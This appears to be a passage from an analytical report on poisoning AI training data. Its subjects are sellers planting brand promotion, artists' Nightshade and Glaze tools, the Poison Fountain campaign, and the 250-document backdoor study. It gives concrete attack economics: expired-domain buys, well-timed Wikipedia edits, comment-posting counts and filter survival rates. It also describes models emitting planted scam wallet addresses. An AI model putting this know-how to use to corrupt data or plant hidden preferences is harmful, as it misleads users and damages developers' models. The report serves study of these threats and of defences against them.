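Another test that Tannenbaum reports may show how much a brand gains from being remembered by a model. ChatGPT answered 16 questions ten times each, and four of the questions never produced a citation. In those 40 answers, two established brands appeared 30 and 28 times, and a smaller competitor never appeared. Tannenbaum cautions that the model may have used sources it didn't show. If it was answering from memory, the established brands presumably appeared because of years of real customers and press coverage, which a seller can't easily fake.

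Planted text may also reach several models at once, because many developers draw on the same sources, such as Common Crawl. A preference planted in a model that other developers use as a grader might spread to models that never saw the planted page. GPT-4o graded the answers used in preference training for one of Parikh's open models, and that training moved the model's picks about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. Parikh could test this link properly in only one model, and the true effect could be as small as 2 points.

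### Poisoning as a by-product of GEO

GEO articles can enter training data without the seller intending it, and this is the best reply to the sceptics. The seller has already paid C, the cost in the break-even condition, to influence today's answers, so delay and uncertainty reduce any gain from later models but can't turn it into a loss. The sceptics' argument explains why almost nobody would pay solely to poison training data, but the data could still be contaminated as a side effect.

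Open advertising has no such side effect. The ads that websites load automatically from advertising networks don't make it into training text, Graf and colleagues found. Promotional prose can, and when they had a model rewrite planted text, as some developers do with their training data, about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, add that models may absorb more fabricated content than people do, because people get bored with repetition. Wang Sheng, an executive at the state news site People's Daily Online, is more doubtful, and told Beijing Youth Daily that crawled content isn't necessarily believed and that low-quality promotion may end up as noise.

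The clearest evidence that planted commercial content has reached finished models comes from fraud. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code written by the chatbot. The code sent the key to the user's wallet to a scam website. Chen, Saba and colleagues report in *Scam2Prompt* (2025) that the fraudsters had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites where both programmers and AI systems would find it.

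Chen and colleagues then tested how common the problem was. They had AI models turn known scam pages into ordinary programming requests, then gave the requests to four models. About 4.2 percent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The team then took 1,377 requests that had produced malicious addresses in all four models and gave them to seven newer models from six developers. These models produced malicious addresses 12.9 to 47.3 percent of the time, partly because the team had selected requests that had already caused the problem. The models could not search the web, so the addresses most likely came from training. A model that has learned a scam address keeps it after the site is gone, whereas a search engine can remove the site from its results.

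Older spam has also left traces in AI models. Developers build a model's vocabulary from strings of characters that recur often in a large sample of text, and GPT-4o's vocabulary includes long Chinese phrases from pornography and gambling sites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) estimates that pages connected with one of these phrases made up 0.5 percent of the model's Chinese pretraining data. OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check this estimate. The spammers presumably wanted search traffic and gained nothing when their phrases entered the vocabulary.

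Neither case shows an ordinary brand winning recommendations because a model trained on its GEO articles. Someone could test for this by switching off web search and asking successive models about a brand that has run a long campaign. The Chinese bicycle brand would be a good candidate because its articles began to appear in June 2024, and several generations of models could have been trained on them since.

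### Sellers who could afford to wait

Large brands have the money and patience to target training data, and their names stay in use for decades. They also have reason to be dissatisfied, since in Parikh's results the brands that models name and then pass over are mostly market leaders. But they have more to lose from exposure than an unknown maker of wristbands, and they can afford every lawful alternative. Fraudsters have less to fear for their reputations, and the operation behind the $2,500 theft was still running nine months later.

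Companies that supply training data are better placed than either. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer can get text into training without relying on a crawler. A contractor that writes or grades answers for fine-tuning works at the stage where Parikh saw brand preferences change. Such suppliers could in principle sell placements to advertisers, with a far better chance of success than any website owner. None of the cases described so far involves such a supplier, and the larger ones have good reason to stay honest. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for News Corp's licensing deal with OpenAI. Even a 1 percent chance of losing a contract of that size would cost the supplier $2.5 million on average, which is a lot for an advertiser to cover when nobody can verify the placement. A small grading contractor would risk much less.

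## The case for creators corrupting work taken without consent

Sellers can manipulate retrieval or buy ads more cheaply than they can poison training data, but neither option helps an illustrator who objects to the training itself. Artists who defend poisoning argue that developers took their pictures without asking, that they are now losing commissions to the resulting image generators, and that they have no other way to refuse that developers must respect.

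In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, the book-cover and video-game artist Mignon Zakuga described how several would-be clients left her waiting list and used AI-generated images instead, many of which resembled her own dark, ethereal style. Well-known artists face imitation on a larger scale. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, users of the image generator Midjourney enter the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski up to 150,000 times a month.

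*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists. Of those who answered, 54 percent said generative AI had reduced their income and 43 percent gave a neutral answer. Eighty percent thought they were competing with it. The 54 and 80 percent figures would probably be lower among all artists, because the team recruited mostly through artists' online networks and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on their work, which would attract people with a grievance.

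### Opt-outs and who obeys them

The main way to refuse consent is robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of a website. It names crawlers and lists the pages each should leave alone, but it can't stop a crawler that ignores it. A less common method is the "NoAI" tag, which the art-sharing site DeviantArt proposed for a page's code. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites. Another uncommon method is ai.txt, a file which the company Spawning introduced. Developers are supposed to check it when they download a picture for training, so an owner can still refuse after the picture's address has entered a dataset.

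Many artists can't use even the simplest of these. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of which ran on hosting services that don't let customers edit the file. Squarespace, the most common host, offers a switch to refuse AI crawlers, but only 17 percent of the artists there had turned it on. Refusal is much more common among large publishers. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79 percent of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites refused at least one training crawler in January 2026.

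Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends largely on its purpose. On test sites run by Liu and colleagues, the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but ByteDance's did not. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that the figure was 30 percent by the fourth. But TollBit sells a paywall for bots, and its figures include programs that fetch a page live for a user. OpenAI holds that robots.txt may not apply to those programs, because a person asked for the page, and it removed its promise of compliance for them in December 2025 (PPC Land reports the change). Anthropic says all its bots obey. The rise in TollBit's figures is therefore weak evidence that the big American companies' training crawlers are breaking the rules. ByteDance's crawler does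 appear to break them, since in the first half of 2026 it reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

Opting out is also becoming simpler. In autumn 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to honour a single robots.txt entry that opts a site out of training by all four. Anthropic already supports it, OpenAI promises to do so within months, and Google and Microsoft plan to start in early 2027, according to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*. *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft и Anthropic согласовали единый способ отказа от сбора данных* (2026) reports that Meta welcomed the idea but had not said it would comply.

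An artist's robots.txt file leaves two gaps even if every large company keeps its word. It covers only the artist's own site, not copies that fans or clients post elsewhere, and it can't remove pictures that a developer has already collected. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, compared opting out after training to "putting the toothpaste back in the tube". Poisoning doesn't close the second gap either, because altering a picture now doesn't change the copies developers already have.

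Courts could compensate artists for past copying, but they are slow. Liu and colleagues counted more than thirty copyright suits in progress, and Fast Company Middle East found that artists had had few legal victories. An opt-out that AI developers ignore may at least help artists in court. Daily Maverick's *‘Extraction without compensation’* (2026) notes that a robots.txt file leaves a dated public record of refusal, and that claimants in Canada, the United States and Britain have cited such files in their complaints.

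### Making a licence the cheaper choice

Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, lead the team behind the two best-known tools. Glaze, a style cloak, makes small changes to a picture that are meant to stop a model from learning the artist's style. Nightshade, a concept poison, alters pictures in ways meant to make a model trained on them confuse one thing with another, such as a hat with a cake. Zhao said on a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

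*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) sets out the economic argument. A developer that ignores an opt-out faces no penalty, because the artist has no reliable way of finding out. If some scraped pictures are poisoned, the developer must pay to screen them or risk having to go back to an older version of its model. The poison works if it makes unlicensed pictures cost more than licensed ones, even if it doesn't destroy the model.

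That isn't quite enough, because a developer can also do without the pictures. It will buy a licence only if

L < T and L < O

where L is the price of the licence, T is the cost of taking the pictures without permission (screening, any damage that gets past it, and legal risk) and O is what the developer would lose by leaving the pictures out. Nightshade raises T but has no effect on O. Shan and colleagues count it as a success if developers detect poisoned pictures and discard them, and for an artist who only wants to be left alone, it is. But that artist earns no fee.

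For a single artist, O is close to zero. LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset often used to train image generators, contains 600 million images, and a developer would hardly notice the loss of a few hundred. O is worth paying for only when one seller controls a large or distinctive collection, or when many artists withhold their work together.

The effect on T may also be small. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion model, a widely used image generator, at about $600,000. If a million poisoned pictures forced a developer to repeat that training, T would rise by 60 cents a picture. Newer models can cost far more to train, which would justify higher fees, but their developers can also spend more on screening.

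The payments AI companies have actually made suggest that a rights holder's size and the legal risk to the company matter more than poisoning. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites stopped refusing OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. News Corp's deal, worth an estimated $250 million, covers a whole group of newspapers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That case involved pirated books, not pictures on pages open to any crawler. Still, $3,000 is 5,000 times the 60 cents in the example, and the writers obtained it without altering their work.

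Individual artists also have trouble collecting licence fees. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) points out that Reddit and Tumblr both decided to sell their users' data to AI developers. When a platform holds the right to license what its users upload, making unlicensed data more expensive may enrich the platform rather than the artist.

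### Private protection and shared benefits

A style cloak mainly serves the artist who uses it. People who want to imitate an artist typically fine-tune a model on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures, so an artist who cloaks every new picture can spoil much of the imitator's material without anyone's help. Concept poison targets the base model that everybody uses. If it leads a developer to buy licences or respect opt-outs, artists who never altered a picture benefit as much as those who did. Altering a single picture can take hours, according to Zakuga, and the artist can sometimes see the changes. Each artist is therefore tempted to leave the work to others.

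Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to change a model by altering its own data. Suppose the group supplies a share α of the data that a firm trains on. Its members add a signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark, and pair it with the label they want the model to learn. Their success, S(α), is the chance that the trained model gives this label to a new item that carries the signal. For a firm that trains the best possible classifier, *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simple form of the result:

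S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. A rare signal needs only a small group, because little ordinary data contradicts it. If one ordinary item in 10,000 carries the signal, a group with 0.5 percent of the data will succeed at least 98 percent of the time. If one in 100 carries it, the formula guarantees that group nothing, and a group would need about 9 percent of the data to be sure of succeeding 90 percent of the time.

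Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model to tag each one with skills such as web development. The simulated group put a rarely used character into its résumés and changed their labels to the skill it wanted. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5 percent of the total, was enough to make the model reliably assign that skill to new résumés containing the character. When the group could change only the text and not the labels, it had to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole set.

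Artists have a harder task than the freelancers, who could choose a signal that nobody else used. To spoil a model's pictures of dogs, artists have to outweigh all the ordinary pictures of dogs, which make up about 0.1 percent of a typical dataset. If an image generator behaved like the classifier in the formula, artists would need about 1 percent of LAION-Aesthetic, or 6 million pictures, to be sure of spoiling 90 percent of requests for a dog. A smaller group might succeed, since the formula gives only a guaranteed minimum level of success. Nightshade is designed to give each altered picture far more influence on the model than an ordinary one, and Shan and colleagues report success in their tests with fewer than 100 pictures per concept.

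Hardt and colleagues also modelled who would join such a group, building on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Joining costs c. Members receive the full benefit S(α), while outsiders receive γS(α), where γ is the fraction of the benefit that reaches people who didn't help. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) − c > γS(α), which means

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose complete success is worth 1 and the burden of joining is 0.05. If outsiders get none of the benefit, as with a style cloak, an artist should join once the expected success exceeds 0.05. If outsiders get 90 percent of the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.5. At 96 percent it is 1.25, which is more than complete success, so a self-interested artist would never join.

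If a group can reach the threshold, it can sustain itself from then on, but somebody may have to subsidise its first members. The Chicago team partly does this by giving its tools away, though artists still have to spend time using them. Taylor and colleagues suggest that websites could alter pictures automatically when users upload them, which would save each artist most of that time. A large studio has less need of a subsidy. Shan and colleagues imagine Disney poisoning its own pictures of Cinderella. Because Disney owns that version of the character, it would keep most of the benefit.

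### Who uses the tools and why

Artists have downloaded Glaze almost seven million times, according to University of Chicago Magazine. They downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and by June 2025 the two tools together had almost nine million downloads, the University of Cambridge reported. That leaves roughly two million for Nightshade. The free-rider argument would explain the difference, but so might Glaze's earlier release, and downloads don't show how many people use a tool or how many pictures they alter.

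Of the 203 artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues, 169 had done something to protect themselves against AI, and 71 percent of that group, or about 59 percent of the whole sample, had used Glaze. Nightshade came up only among the other methods that artists mentioned. The sample probably overstates use of both tools, because the researchers, who included members of the Glaze team, recruited through artists' professional networks. Jiang and colleagues write that researchers still know little about how artists use either tool.

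Money is only part of the reason artists object. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, most of whom earned nothing from their art. They objected mainly to the lack of consent and to the harm done to artists who do depend on sales. One had stopped posting pictures online. Another had seen fan fiction writers ask at the top of their stories not to be scraped, but doubted that this would stop anyone. A third welcomed poisoning, hoping that corrupted data would make image generators produce stranger and more interesting pictures.

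The free-rider model leaves out motives like these because it counts only the results of joining. An artist who values the act of refusal benefits immediately, whether or not the poison works and even if other artists do nothing. Zakuga, who runs each new picture through both tools, found some comfort in them and called them "the best solution we have now". Adoption could therefore stay high even if the tools have little effect on developers, so the number of downloads is poor evidence that poisoning works.

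### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, uses a similar method for a different purpose. On its website, the group says it wants to damage machine intelligence, which it calls a threat to the human species. It gives website owners links they can hide in their pages so that AI crawlers collect corrupted data, in this case computer code with logic errors and other bugs. According to Futurism, an insider told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies. The insider argued that nobody can now stop the technology from spreading and that "what's left is weapons".

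When an artist poisons pictures to win a licensing deal, a developer can end the dispute by paying for the pictures or leaving them alone. Payment would not satisfy Poison Fountain, because its members would object just as much to a model trained entirely on licensed data. An artist can also announce that a portfolio is poisoned and hope that developers will avoid it, whereas Poison Fountain succeeds only if developers take its data without noticing the poison.

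### Harm to bystanders and small developers

Successful poisoning also worsens results for the many people who use an AI model but had no part in building it. TechRadar compares poisoning to polluting a well. Mihai, in *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*, describes the artists' case as self-defence, but warns that others could use similar methods to corrupt data in medicine or finance.

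Artists can reply that Nightshade affects only developers who train on pictures they had no permission to use, and that those developers are responsible for what they sell. Zhao also says that Nightshade doesn't interfere with traditional AI tools such as classifiers, which sort images rather than create them. If so, a poisoned drawing is unlikely to affect software that reads medical scans. This defence is much weaker for Poison Fountain, whose faulty code could end up in software used by people who have never taken anyone's work.

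The claim about permission also has exceptions. If an artist posts an altered picture on a platform that sells its users' data, a developer that pays for the data still receives the poisoned picture. The artist may never have knowingly agreed to the sale, but the developer licensed the data, as defenders of poisoning say developers should.

Groups can also influence a model without making it much worse. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulated fans who promote a song by choosing where to place it in their playlists. With less than 0.01 percent of the training data, they could increase the song's recommendations up to 40-fold, while the overall quality of recommendations barely fell. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also gives the 40-fold figure. Concept poison has to do noticeable damage, because otherwise a developer has no reason to pay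 for a licence.

The objection about small developers is harder to answer. The Blaze reports Zhao as saying that it would be difficult to do real damage to the largest models, which train on billions of pictures. A university group or start-up that updates an open model with a smaller collection is more exposed and has less money for screening. It may also have downloaded a public dataset without knowing that some artists in it had refused. Shan and colleagues reply that smaller companies have no incentive to respect opt-outs, whereas larger ones have promised to. That is a good reason to want some pressure on small developers, but poison can harm researchers who never saw a refusal as well as companies that ignored one.

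If the artists' strategy succeeds and poisoning makes licences the normal way to obtain pictures, small developers could suffer because companies that can afford large deals would have a further advantage. Lower fees for small or non-commercial developers would reduce this problem, but individual artists would need an organisation to negotiate them.

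## What it takes to get planted text into training data

Early researchers on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an outsider with little money could get content into the data. They found one method for images and another for text, neither of which required access to a developer's systems.

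### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many datasets for training image models contain links and captions but not the pictures, which would take up too much storage and often belong to other people. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes when the list is already years old. Some of the domain names will have expired by then, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

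Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten image datasets that are distributed as lists of links. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 pictures at 0.15 cents each. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the team bought six domains from each, served no pictures and logged the requests. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

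This route is now partly closed. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets published a hash of each picture, a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if the picture changes. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But websites often resize or compress their pictures, and the check rejects those too. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer that insisted on a match would have lost 62 percent of the pictures it could still download. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

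Planted text can get into training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove bad edits quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of past edits and reversals that 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25 percent in one. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would lower these figures.

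How much this matters depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimated that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27 percent of a pretraining dataset. If that estimate builds on the 6.5 percent figure, Wikipedia would have to make up about 4 percent of the dataset. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to pretrain Olmo 3, so the same attack would reach about 0.004 percent of them.

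Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report whether the foundation changed its procedure. Wikipedia would be a poor place for most advertisers to plant text anyway. A maker of standing desks, for example, would struggle to find a dozen articles where mentioning its desks looked natural.

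### From a comment box to a training set

Comment sections are a more promising route for a seller, because they appear on all kinds of websites and accept text from strangers. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a planted comment was to end up in training data by following it through each step of preparing the data. They began with 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, and found signs of a comment section on 3.4 percent of them.

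To avoid harming real websites, they posted nothing. They took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced an existing comment with a planted question and answer, about 37 words long on average. They then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. The first tool reduces a page to plain text, dropping menus and other clutter, and 71.9 percent of the planted comments were still there afterwards. Then came the Olmo team's simple rules, its English filter and its quality filter, which together passed 5.5 percent of the pages that reached them. The inclusion probability is therefore

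0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

The table shows the same calculation for a million crawled pages, if someone tried to plant a comment on every one.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
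| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters judge whole pages, so a planted comment's survival depends mostly on the page it sits on. The share of pages that passed the filters fell only from 7.2 percent with their original comments to 5.5 percent with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which versions had survived, but this did not significantly raise the survival rate. One comment that passed every filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The quality filter removes bad writing but cannot check facts, so it gives little protection against well-written lies about a product.

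To reach 0.13 percent of Common Crawl, an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments, which would mean 34 million comments in a crawl of a billion pages. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but this comparison overstates the threat because it assumes an attacker could post on all those pages. A seller would want to know the cost of posting far fewer comments.

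### The cost of 250 surviving documents

The usual target is 250 documents, a figure from an experiment reported by Anthropic. About that many were enough to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger) in models of very different sizes. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, a seller would have to try roughly 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 documents into the data. Only about 6,300 of those pages have a comment section, and skipping the rest takes almost no effort, so the seller would have to post about 6,300 comments.

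A seller might need even fewer comments, because the sample covered the whole web and the English filter removed about 60 percent of the pages that reached it. Commenting only on English pages would avoid most of that loss and might reduce the number needed to about 2,600.

Other obstacles raise the number. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 23 percent let visitors post without an account. A crawler also has to return after the comment is posted. The estimate assumes this happens, because the sample contained only pages that Common Crawl had visited.

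Moderation is the largest unknown. About 85 percent of the pages in the larger count used WordPress, a program for running websites. According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the software tests each new comment and holds any that fail until the site's owner approves them. New sites on the blog host Edublogs hold every first-time commenter's post by default, according to Edublogs' *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings*. WordPress also comes with a spam filter, Akismet, whose makers claim that it is 99.99 percent accurate and has blocked more than 574 billion pieces of spam. Akismet works only if the owner switches it on, and it may be less accurate on comments that read like a customer's opinion than on ordinary spam.

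The study by Graf and colleagues can't settle how much moderators would remove. The team tested posting only on private copies of WordPress that accepted anonymous comments, and every method it tried worked. If moderators and spam filters remove a share m of the comments before a crawler arrives, the seller has to post

6,300 / (1 − m)

comments. That comes to 12,600 if they remove half, 63,000 if they remove 90 percent and 630,000 if they remove 99 percent.

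Graf and colleagues do not estimate the cost of posting, but a rough estimate is possible. If a worker paid $5 an hour spends two minutes on each comment, each costs about 17 cents, and 6,300 cost about $1,050. That is close to the $1,000 that the desk maker in the earlier example spent on writing and placing its text. If 90 percent of comments are removed, the cost rises to $10,500, and at 99 percent it reaches $105,000. Software could post far more cheaply, but spam filters can recognise a burst of automated comments more easily.

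A seller may also need far more than 250 documents, because a general preference for a brand differs from a backdoor. When Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company to another, they measured the planted text as a share of all training tokens, and the smallest share they tried was 0.001 percent. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that is 10 million tokens. A 37-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 200,000 comments would have to survive, and the seller would have to post about 5 million. Posting that many at 17 cents each would cost about $840,000, even if moderators removed none. The cost would be higher for the many models trained on several trillion tokens. The seller could therefore spend about a thousand dollars or close to a million, depending on whether the effect is determined by the number of planted documents or by their share of the data.

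### Advertisements, articles and rewritten text

Buying ad space instead of posting comments doesn't get an advertiser's text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots for automatically placed ads on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text ads. Nearly 93 percent of the slots were empty, because the ad loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of all the ads were in separate frames that the text-extraction tool can't read. About 6 percent of the slots did contain readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds of it was suggested topics that Google shows in unsold slots, and the rest was stray computer code.

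The team left out sponsored articles, which a website publishes as its own text. These resemble the promotional articles in the Chinese GEO network much more than banner ads do. A sponsored article is the main text of its page, so it should survive extraction, and placing it doesn't require a comment box. Dolma 3's English filter would discard the 1,185 articles about the Chinese bicycle brand. But if a Chinese developer kept Chinese text and its other filters were as strict as Dolma 3's were on comment pages, about 14 percent of the articles, or roughly 160, would pass. This assumes that the developer's crawler could reach them and that they were not near copies of each other. The brand would then have placed not many fewer than 250 articles in the training data at no extra cost.

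Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages that had passed all the filters, as some developers do before training. The claim that one company was better than another survived in 65 percent of pages, but cruder poison mostly disappeared, with strings of random characters surviving in about 1 percent and the trigger phrase for one type of backdoor in 7 percent. Rewriting therefore defends well against sabotage but poorly against promotion, because paraphrasing a recommendation usually preserves it. With rewriting, the seller would need about 9,700 comments instead of 6,300.

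A filter aimed at comments would do more. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments before extracting the text, judge them separately from the rest of the page, or compare older and newer copies of a page to see what outsiders have added. Stripping comments would keep out almost all text planted this way, but would also remove a great deal of honest discussion. None of these measures would stop promotional articles that a site publishes willingly.

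All these survival rates come from one openly documented set of tools, and the rates for the leading companies' models could be higher or lower. The quality threshold alone makes a large difference. Dolma 3 kept 47 percent of the pages that reached its quality filter. If a developer kept only 10 percent, a seller would need nearly 30,000 comments for 250 documents to survive.

### Confirmed cases

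Nobody has publicly confirmed that a seller has deliberately poisoned the training data of a chatbot or image generator to promote a product. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain route. In a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images. The new owner, a speculator, answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the dataset after that would have received the ad, but the speculator was presumably trying to reach human visitors. In LAION-400M, the team checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing that looked malicious.

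Commercial spam has entered real training data. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* found that material such as gambling and pornography made up 2.14 percent of the Chinese text in mC4, an open dataset of web pages. One page from a news site was mostly ordinary news, but the name of a gambling game appeared 67 times at the top and bottom. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, 46.6 percent of the Chinese entries longer than two characters were spam or similar junk, compared with none in GPT-4's. GPT-4o often could not repeat these phrases when asked. The spammers were probably after search traffic, but the amount of spam shows that filters can miss commercial text on a large scale.

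The scam addresses that Chen and colleagues found in AI-written code are closer to a case of deliberate planting. Four models from three companies produced addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains, which suggests that the companies had trained on some of the same pages. About a quarter of the requests given to the newer models named a scam site outright, which could explain some of the addresses, but on the 1,035 requests that didn't, the models still produced malicious addresses between 14 and 49 percent of the time.

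The case that cost a ChatGPT user $2,500 also shows why a planted page can succeed. The user wanted code to buy tokens on a trading platform that had no official tool for this, and the fraudsters' documentation described exactly that task. Little genuine material competed with it, as with the invented hot-dog championship. But Chen and colleagues infer contamination from what the models wrote, without seeing the training data. Nobody has shown whether ChatGPT learned the fraudsters' address in training or found it online, or whether the fraudsters had training data in mind.

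Spammers have poisoned the training data of an older kind of AI system, the spam filter, for profit. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how they reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", because Gmail's filter learned partly from users' reports. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The paper also reproduces a black-market post about using Google against a competitor.

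Unlike a seller targeting a chatbot, the spammers could add labelled examples directly to the filter's training data through their reports, and check the result by sending more email. Google also had defences that are harder to apply to the open web, such as limiting how many examples each user contributed. Gmail's experience shows that people will poison training data when they have direct access to it and can easily see the results, which is not yet true of pretraining.

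The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no seller has tried. A planted comment looks like any other comment, and the developers best placed to find a campaign rarely publish their data. They could search it for coordinated promotion, starting with brands known to have bought such promotion, but outsiders can search only open datasets.

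## Whether planted promotion survives in the finished model

Planted text that gets through the filters helps a seller only if the model learns the intended preference from it and keeps that preference through fine-tuning. Outsiders can't test this on a commercial chatbot, so researchers have trained their own models, some on clean data and some on data they had poisoned, and compared the two.

### The 250-document experiment

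In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) arrived at the figure of 250 documents by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest.

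The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not reliably produce this behaviour in any model, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, so larger models would require far more poisoned documents.

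Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of clean text, and the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. In shorter tests on an existing model, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The team did not test whether these backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the data at all, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. A seller could lengthen its own article, but could not easily lengthen a comment on somebody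 else's page.

### Why a brand preference is harder to plant

A rare trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents and a few are enough, as with the rare signals that Hardt and colleagues studied. But planted praise for a brand such as Citroen usually has to outweigh whatever the model learns from years of reviews, news and forum arguments about it.

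An advertiser also needs the effect to appear when a shopper asks an ordinary question. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it reads a secret phrase would not help, because shoppers won't type the phrase and gibberish can't promote a product. Publishers may have a use for it, however. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that a publisher could put the phrase on its own pages, so that a chatbot that retrieved them without permission could not write a useful answer. This would work only if someone had already planted the backdoor in the chatbot's model.

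### Planted preferences between known brands

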